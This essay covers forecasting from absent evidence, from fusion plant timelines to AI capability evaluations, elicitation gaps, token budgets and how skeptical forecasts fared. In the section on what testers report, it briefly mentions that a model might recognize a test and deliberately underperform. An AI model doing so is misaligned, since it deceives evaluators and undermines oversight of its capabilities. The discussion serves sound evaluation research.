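These percentages are based only on the number of years, and a forecaster who considers what a plant requires should give much lower ones for the near future. Someone has to build a machine that has a high scientific gain, runs for long periods instead of seconds, and produces more electricity than it uses. They also have to solve the tritium and materials problems. Much of this has to happen in order, because engineers cannot fully test a reactor wall until they have a reactor that produces the radiation the wall must withstand.

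Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the *Financial Times* that he was confident a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects early plants to need about ten years of testing, which would put a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds, too short for commercial use.

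If a commercial plant always comes at least ten years after the first successful pilot plant, the lack of a pilot plant today rules out a commercial one before late 2036. It is much weaker evidence about the longer term. Suppose that, before considering this, someone gives a 50% chance of a commercial plant within 30 years, with every year equally likely. In two-thirds of the cases where the commercial plant arrives in that time, there would be no pilot plant today, so the lack of one lowers the chance only to 40%.

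Outsiders would also see a plant coming, because a company needs land, permits, a grid connection and years of construction, none of which are easy to hide. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which has raised more money than any other fusion company, applied in 2026 to connect a plant to the American grid. Tyler August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?* that the date on the application is in the 2030s.

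Helion, an American company, is an exception because it is building its power plant, Orion, in Washington State before its prototype has worked. Łysoń (2026) reports in *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* that the state's health department granted Helion two radiation licenses, which allowed it to start building the generator section. If Helion's method works, the gap between the first net electricity and a commercial plant could be much shorter than Cowley's ten years.

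### The leading projects in late 2026

Helion said in 2021 that its prototype, Polaris, might demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, and later that its Orion plant would supply Microsoft by 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that Helion has since weakened both goals. The company's website now lists only "initial operations" for 2028, without defining them, and an executive said that Orion would not reach its full 50 megawatts that year. The goal for Polaris has changed from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy become electricity.

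Helion aims to recover most of the energy it puts into the fuel directly as electricity, without a steam turbine. By Wurzel and Hsu's formula, this could produce surplus electricity even below breakeven, but only with very high efficiencies. If the efficiencies a and b are 0.95 and 0.9, a scientific gain of 0.5 leaves 0.28 units of electricity to sell for every unit used. If both are 0.8, the same machine uses more electricity than it produces.

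Two physicists published doubts about Helion's plan in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses, though he calls himself pessimistic about all fusion companies. The design also requires the nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably could not. Helion replies that it recovers energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest and finishes each pulse before the nuclei cool. It publishes less than its competitors, so outsiders can't easily check these claims. Helion's net-electricity result is two years late, and the company has since set a weaker goal, which is some evidence for the critics.

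CFS relies on a more conventional design. Its tokamak, SPARC, uses new superconducting magnets that produce a stronger field, so it can be much smaller than ITER and still aim for a similar triple product. Shankland (2026) said in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an August post on the company's own blog, that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". CFS designed it for a scientific gain above 10 and expects to pass 1 comfortably. Shankland writes that experts worried most about whether anyone could build the magnets, and that CFS has now tested thirteen of the main ones. The power plant, ARC, would come later. Proctor (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* that investors put in more money for that work in July.

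ITER is moving more slowly. According to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), workers installed the seventh of the nine sections of its main chamber in late November and should install the last two by mid-2027. NIF has kept improving since 2022. By May 2025 it had passed breakeven eight times, with a best scientific gain of 4.13, but even that shot probably released only about 2% of the energy the lasers drew from the grid. Pacific Fusion, a newer company, wants to release more fusion energy than its machine stores at the start of each shot, which nobody has done before. It is aiming for 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion breaks ground on New Mexico facility* (2026).

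### Results that would change the estimate

The next important result will probably come from SPARC. Many physicists already expect it to pass breakeven, so failure should change their forecasts much more than success. Suppose someone gives SPARC an 80% chance of passing breakeven by 2030, and success would add 5 percentage points to their probability of a commercial plant by 2045. By the rule for missing precursors, failure must then lower that probability by 20 points.

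The reverse is true of Helion. Someone who gives Polaris a 5% chance of producing net electricity by the end of 2028, and would raise their estimate for fusion as a whole by 40 points if outside physicists confirmed that result, should lower that estimate by only about 2 points if the deadline passes without it. Another missed date from Helion would therefore be weak evidence about fusion as a whole.

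Progress on the neglected parts of a plant would also be informative. A reactor that made as much tritium as it burned, or a wall that lasted for months under reactor conditions, would remove an obstacle that raising the triple product cannot. Contracts and investments are weaker evidence. The head of the industry's trade association says that agreements to buy fusion power show it is on the horizon, but Helion pushed back its own dates after signing such an agreement with Microsoft.

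## Elicitation: what a test of an AI system fails to show

The laser at the National Ignition Facility ran for thirteen years before it passed breakeven, so its earlier failures showed only what its operators had achieved with it by then. Tests of AI systems have the same weakness to a greater degree, because people can often get much better results from an unchanged model by giving it a tool or more time. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on a small amount of data) and other effort that testers use to bring out what a system can do.

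A model that completes a task can do it, unless it had seen the answer beforehand or somebody helped it, but a failure may mean either that the model is incapable or that the testers went about it badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. Another team then put the same model in a new scaffold, the program around a model that lets it use tools and act on the results. The model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

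Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show the least a model can do but not the most. This is logically correct, because a method nobody has tried might succeed where others failed. They also think that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. That depends on how likely the test was to reveal the capability if the model had it.

### Three gaps between a test score and what AI can do

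An elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got from a model and what more effort could get from the same model. The means to close it often already exist. The testers may have set a low budget, left out a tool or written a confusing prompt, and someone with more money or patience could get a better result the same day.

Better methods also appear after the test. A model that fails in March may succeed in December because someone has invented a better scaffold. No test in March can measure that improvement, so testers have to allow for it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) suggests a safety buffer, with developers taking precautions before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

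Finally, developers have unreleased models, and outsiders learn little about those by testing released ones. Anthropic gave the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) a version of its model Mythos Preview to test when the model was not on general sale. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks from start to finish.

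These gaps differ in how they affect forecasts of when a capability will arrive. Poor testing can hide a capability that already exists. A new method can elicit a capability from an old model at any time, without a large training run that outsiders might notice. The release of a previously private model can make a capability available to the public at once.

### How much a failed test should lower the estimate

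Suppose testers examine 200 models, 100 of which have a certain capability, so each model has a 50% chance of being capable before the test. Assume no incapable model passes. If the test catches 90% of the capable models, the other 10 fail along with the 100 incapable ones, so a model that fails has a 10 in 110 chance of being capable, or about 9%. If the test catches only 40%, 60 capable models fail, and the chance is 60 in 160, or 37.5%.

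A test's sensitivity is the share of capable models it detects. As with missing evidence in general, a negative result is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the test is more sensitive. For a single negative result to lower the chance that a model has the capability from 50% to 1%, the test would need a sensitivity of about 99%.

Testers seldom know how sensitive their test is, but later work sometimes reveals it. In its first test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws that it could exploit with the better scaffold and several attempts. If a tester had put the chance that the model could exploit one of those flaws at 50%, a failure should have lowered that estimate only to 49%. Researchers can also train models to hide an ability and see which methods recover it. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study that compared methods this way, recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

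### Why repeating the same test adds little

Five failures look much more convincing than one. If each run of the test had an independent 40% chance of detecting a capable model, all five would miss it only 8% of the time, and five failures would lower the chance that the model is capable from 50% to 7%.

Repeated runs of one test usually fail for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than failures with unrelated methods. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being capable, and the test's scaffold suits only half of capable models. The test catches those models 80% of the time and never catches the others, so a single run catches 40% of capable models. Five failures would lower the chance that the model is capable only to 33%, and further runs would barely lower it more, because half of capable models fail this test however often they take it. Two failures with two unrelated methods,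 each of which catches 40% of capable models, would lower it to 26%.

AI models often repeat the same answer when they can try a problem many times. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem, and stopped a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the models got no feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs in mathematics, medicine and one of the two software benchmarks stopped for this reason, often with most of the budget unused. Nearly all the benefit of trying again came from the first three or four answers.

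*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI agents that were training another model to improve it. On HumanEval, a programming test, the score rose by about 62 points, but 52 of those came in the first half of the agent's budget. On harder tasks, agents used the extra budget to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). All four kept improving as the budget grew, but past a certain point, starting a new session helped more than continuing the old one.

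### What testers have gained by trying harder

Davidson and colleagues tried to measure many kinds of improvement on one scale. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model without one that took five times as much computation to train, they say the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Most of the methods they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Where a method needed fine-tuning, this typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training.

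They took these figures from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments of their own. The gains were also often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on tests of that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the computation would, but did not improve its results on many other language tests.

In 2024 METR compared the gains from a developer's further training with the gains testers could add. It gave 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server, to agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With only its initial training, GPT-4 completed 5% of them. OpenAI's further training raised that to 30%, about as large a gain as METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step, which raised the score only to 38%, a difference that was not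 statistically significant.

METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the first jump may be overestimated. It also lacked full access to GPT-4, so a determined developer might have gained more than eight points. Still, the result suggests that it is almost useless to test a model before its developer has trained it to follow instructions and use tools, and that a lot of work after that training may add fairly little.

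Recent results vary much more. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on the same assistant tasks, which involve work such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, changing the scaffold moved the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points if runs spoiled by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points if they are counted as failures. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. However, some of the difference may come from the tools, because the simplest scaffold had a different set from the other two.

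Token budgets can matter as much as scaffolds. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that testers usually allow with larger ones, averaging over six models.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
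| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (work on real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in mathematics were measured on only twelve problems and differed greatly between models. The gains on the two software tests were small, but the usual budgets there were already large, so budgets may still matter. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two tests by about 25%. On the medical test, by contrast, a budget hundreds of times larger hardly helped. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

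Low token budgets understate a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures and might have attributed them to the models' lack of ability instead of the budget.

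The token budget also affects the measured trend. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models complete 80% of the time was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the task length doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, as AISI had estimated earlier, it would double about every three months with the larger one. Testing with too few tokens can therefore mislead forecasters who extend the trend as well as those who rely on a capability not having been shown.

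### When a score overstates what a model is good for

Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a model's answers was right, but someone using the model has to know which answer to trust. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. In half of their runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. A programmer can often provide that kind of feedback by running the code, but a doctor with a difficult case usually can't.

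By mid-2025, the best language models outperformed experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the other 76 (6.6%).

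The models may still have helped a little. Of the people who had them, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The sensitivity calculation applies to this trial too. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone had thought models were equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. A non-significant result would occur 64% of the time in the first case and about 95% in the second, so it should have lowered their estimate of the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. The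 trial is better evidence against a very large benefit, such as a fivefold one.

The disappointing result could mean that the beginners used the models badly or that the models gave bad advice. There is evidence for both. Two-fifths of the beginners with access to models never uploaded a picture. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems they could solve at a computer. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

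In the laboratory trial, the people who used models most did no better than the rest. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found in the trial's transcripts that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. The models of 2026 were more accurate. So the trial found a real weakness in the models of mid-2025, but it is poor evidence about what a beginner could do with later ones.

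### Whether the gaps are growing

Some people think testers are falling further behind developers at elicitation. The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in programming came from the scaffolds that developers sell, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to the post, METR's own scaffold is "almost certainly worse", so METR's chart of time horizons misses these gains.

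METR (2026) found that neither product beat METR's default scaffolds, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This supports the opposite view, that developers have closed most of the gap themselves. They compete for customers, so they have strong reasons to train their models to use tools and recover from mistakes, and models trained this way need only a simple scaffold.

McFadyen and colleagues found evidence for both views. Splitting a budget among ten short attempts helped newer models less than older ones, and on FrontierMath the three newest models compared did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. But newer models generally made better use of very large budgets. Some of the tricks that testers used to need are therefore becoming less important, while a proper test requires a growing budget.

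In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million per run. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average. At that price, running 71 tasks five times each costs roughly $3,550 per model. A government or a criminal group could easily pay that, so it makes little sense to treat those capabilities as missing.

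Competition probably closes the gap fastest in programming, where developers earn a lot and can check answers automatically. Progress may be slower in fields with fewer customers or slower feedback. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five recent models the records of real biology projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the models had relevant knowledge they had not used.

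Whether this is a large elicitation gap depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Whoever writes a useful hint already has a good idea of what matters, and working that out is a large part of a scientist's skill. Scores with hints may be a fair guide to how well the models could assist an experienced biologist, but they are a much weaker guide to whether a model could replace one.

### What a tester has to report

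A failed test is informative only if readers can estimate its sensitivity. They need to know which model the testers used and when, which tools and prompts it had, how large its budget was, and whether its score was still rising when the budget ran out. If the score was still rising, AISI treats it only as a lower bound. Readers also need to know how many different methods the testers tried, and whether the same methods succeed on comparable tasks the model is known to be able to do.

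The reason a system failed also matters. Without feedback, about a third of McFadyen and colleagues' runs on TerminalBench ended because the budget ran out, compared with none on HealthBench. More tokens might have let some of those TerminalBench runs succeed. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells researchers to run a pilot study, fix obvious breakdowns and report methods that did not work. Reports of failed methods are particularly useful to forecasters, because failure with several different methods is much stronger evidence that a system lacks a capability than a single low score.

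Most published tests of language models omit basic details of how they were run. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models. Only 18% of those with accessible full text gave the date of the test. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% said whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

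The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was about 1.3 times that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart, and it was growing. The gap was only a third as large in papers that gave their test date, so the researchers' guesses about when the other papers ran their tests may exaggerate it. Still, a reader who sees a claim in a 2026 journal that AI cannot do something should first check whether the paper is about a cheap model from 2024.

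Even a careful report may depend on information that outsiders can't check. When METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk, it relied partly on its own tests, partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and partly on what OpenAI told it about how the model had been trained and how much more capability anyone could elicit from it. Barnett and Thiergart raise the further problem that a model might recognize a test and deliberately do badly. Repeating the test would not expose this, but fine-tuning the model on correct examples might, though only for tasks that people already know how to do.

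## How arguments from AI's missing abilities have fared

A careful test can establish that today's models lack an ability. Forecasters often infer from this that AI will still lack it years from now, and by December 2026 enough of those forecasts could be checked to judge how reliable the inference is.

### Erdil's argument

Erdil, who estimated the chance of human-level AI from the computation that evolution used, spent most of the same essay criticizing forecasters who start from what AI can do now. The argument has four steps:

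1. If AI already does a task at some minimal level, its past rate of improvement is a good guide to its future rate.
2. If AI cannot do a task at all, there is no rate to extend. Forecasters then tend to assume that future AI will do the same kinds of things as present AI, only better.
3. Most of the economic gains from AI will come from tasks it cannot do yet.
4. So forecasters who start from present abilities will greatly underestimate AI's progress and its effects.

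The evidence for the second step is a series of old forecasts. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, reasoning that a computer can do only what a programmer can spell out as rules. Within a few years, neural networks that learn from examples were doing things no programmer could spell out. Firms mostly used those networks to classify and predict, so some economists described AI as a way to make prediction cheap. That description also became outdated when chatbots and image generators arrived.

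In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could do, such as transcribing speech and judging loan applications. Erdil points out that the table includes none of the abilities that seemed important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and generating images. It is slightly unfair to judge the table as a forecast, because Ng was telling managers what they could use at the time. But anyone who used it to predict the next nine years would have missed most of what happened.

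Frey and Osborne were also less wrong than they look. They expected computers to do best where the "criteria for success are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". That is still true of AI because developers can train a model by trial and error only if something can score its attempts, though Frey and Osborne did not give this reason.

Erdil's most recent example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from a finding that language models could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages. He assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would save 30% of the labor cost of each, and labor is about half the total cost, so these tasks would become 15% cheaper. In Erdil's rough reconstruction, the same money would then buy 17.6%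 more output from these tasks (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.176), which would raise total output by about 0.8% (4.6% × 17.6%).

Erdil accepts this as an estimate for a somewhat better chatbot, but objects to holding the 20% fixed for ten years while AI learns to do new things. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and firms automated half of those, the same calculation would give 5.3%. Most of Acemoglu's ten years are still to come, so nobody can score the forecast yet.

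These examples support the second step, but Erdil chose them, and they are all failures. The argument also implies that AI will gain unfamiliar abilities, with some indication of their order but no dates. An influential study had treated a job's need for scientific skill as a reason to expect language models to affect it less. Erdil argued the opposite, because evolution gave people very efficient ways of seeing and moving but not of reasoning about science. AI should therefore match people in science before it matches them in physical skill, which looks right so far.

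### The skeptics' best case

The better skeptics of 2025 not only listed things AI couldn't do but also explained how models could do so well on tests and still be far from doing people's jobs. Benchmark designers mostly choose questions that a computer can grade, and models have read a great deal of text resembling those questions. High scores might therefore come mostly from memory, in which case rising scores would be a poor guide to progress on unfamiliar work.

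Several observations fit this account. Models needed far more examples than people do to learn something new. They also seemed to fail at puzzles that reasoning alone should solve. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple found that models did no better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks, when they were given a procedure for solving it. And AI didn't seem to be very useful. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools.

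The claim about novelty has fared worst since then. Skeptics had noted that language models had produced no new scientific ideas. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a proof, found by one of its models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. A model that could only repeat what it had read could not have found this proof. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes the result, a counterexample that fits in a five-page paper.

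A narrower version of the claim has survived: models can find new answers to a problem someone has set, but they are much worse when the task calls for judgment and nobody can quickly check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports new tests. In one of them, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

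The skeptics may still be right about data efficiency, but their point was a poor guide to what AI would achieve. Developers have worked around this limitation by letting models practice on huge numbers of problems and by running many copies at once. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. Extra copies help much less when practice is scarce, such as when a new employee has to learn how a particular office works.

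Some skeptics go further and hold that AGI must be far away because it needs an entirely new kind of system. Scott Alexander doubts that this follows. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asks how new the system would have to be and lists the main discoveries behind today's models. The last four came in 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024. Another historian might choose different landmarks, but the longest gap between these four is seven years, so a forecast that allows ten years for the next one needs a special reason.

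### Whether AI is useful yet

Sales are evidence that customers find AI useful. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Todd later calculated that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July.

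The effect on the whole economy is much harder to see. American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, November 2026).

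These findings are compatible. Even if all of that $100 billion came from American customers, it would be about a third of 1% of the US economy. If those customers got value worth three times what they paid, the total gain would be about 1%, spread over several years, and ordinary variation in productivity could easily hide it. The skeptics are right that AI has not transformed the economy. But productivity figures would look much the same whether the models were mediocre or were very capable and had been in use for only a few years, so the figures are poor evidence about what models can do.

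### Floor effects and sudden gains

Erdil wrote in March 2025 that there were no good benchmarks for remote work. He argued that if there were, AI would do very badly on all of them, and that extending its scores in a straight line might put success decades or centuries away.

Seven months later, Mazeika and colleagues published such a benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. A forecaster who assumed a steady gain of 2.5 points a year, starting from zero a year earlier, would have expected 41% in 2041. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026.

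Scores can stay near zero and then rise sharply because a long task gives an AI many chances to fail. If the AI has the same chance of getting each step of a project right, and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing the project is the chance of getting one step right raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps |
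|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

An AI whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% has halved its errors, but it still almost never completes a 50-step project. When the per-step rate rises from 90% to 99%, the completion rate rises from half a percent to 61%. A forecaster who tracks only completed projects sees years of failure and then a sudden jump.

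Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether language models really gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected examples of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule produced most of these leaps. Over 92% of the examples they checked on one large benchmark appeared under two rules, both of which gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule.

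*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit.

The dispute may not matter to a customer, because an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, and the leap from useless to useful is real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. It matters to forecasters, who could have used a smooth measure to see the leap coming. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a task, a score of zero mostly shows that the testers should have measured something else, but if Du and colleagues are right, the results for that task may contain no early sign of the ability.

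### Scores and forecasts since 2025

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, was 8% in early 2025 (Phan et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, January 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, though it could use tools and the 2025 models could not. McFadyen and colleagues gained about 12 points on the exam just by letting models use far more tokens, so easier conditions probably explain part of the 66-point rise but are unlikely to explain most of it.

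Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had predicted a best score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

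These forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds, because they all covered the same 18 months. A single unexpected acceleration would have made nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. Most of the questions also concerned benchmark scores and revenue, which can rise quickly without delays from construction or regulation.

People who trusted the trend also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence's writer, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated a new model's horizon at 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the longest horizon was about a working week by November, though METR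 had changed its set of tasks by then.

Plenty of forecasts have missed in the other direction:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 survey: a robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022 | No robot did so by then |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2016: AI reads scans better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Radiologists were still in demand years after the deadline |
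| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | In October 2025 Amodei said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but not everywhere |

Hinton and Amodei were both thinking of what AI could do in favorable conditions, and their forecasts failed partly because hospitals and software companies change slowly. The laundry forecast failed because the researchers expected too much of robots.

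Some forecasts in the same 2016 survey, by Grace and colleagues, were too late. The researchers surveyed expected AI to write a good high school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do it about three years earlier. Scott Alexander reviewed the survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* (*Asterisk*, 2023). He was impressed by how well the near-term forecasts had held up, but much less impressed by the long-range ones, which depended heavily on how the question was worded, as they did in the 2023 survey. Experts can therefore judge fairly well which tasks AI will do within a few years and still have little idea when it will do the rest.

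### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon is one of the few measures on which AI neither started at the lowest score nor quickly reached the highest, so much of the argument about the trend is about this measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR built it. METR collected 228 tasks, mostly in software, and paid professionals to attempt them. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeeded. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks at which too few people succeeded or which nobody could attempt.

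Each model then tries every task several times. METR assumes that its odds of success fall by a constant factor whenever tasks get twice as long. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, then:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

METR fits a curve to the model's results that relates its chance of completing a task to how long the task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. If each doubling of length halves the odds of success, a model with a four-hour horizon completes a third of eight-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model itself may work on them for only minutes.

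An AI that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 of them in a row, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of completing about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length. Progress that looks disappointing on short questions, such as a rise from 99% to 99.5%, can therefore keep an exponential trend in task length going, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) points out.

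### Whether the curve is flattening

The original METR study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

They also offered a reason in their second model, which treats a system's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the "reasoning" that developers began to train in 2024. Each has its own S-curve. In this model, the basic technology began to slow in November 2024 and reasoning would do so in June 2026. Progress would level off soon afterwards unless someone made another breakthrough of the same size. They presented this as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation of METR, and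 said that continued exponential growth was plausible too.

The main weakness of the first fit is that the early data contain practically no information about the ceiling, so the estimate depends on the last few points. An S-curve has the form h = c ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), where h is the horizon, c is the ceiling and x increases steadily with time. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly c × eˣ, an ordinary exponential. Ge and colleagues increased the dependence on the last few points by minimizing squared errors in hours. A 20% error is 48 seconds on a four-minute horizon and 48 minutes on a four-hour one, so the second counts 3,600 times as much. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which weights the two errors equally.

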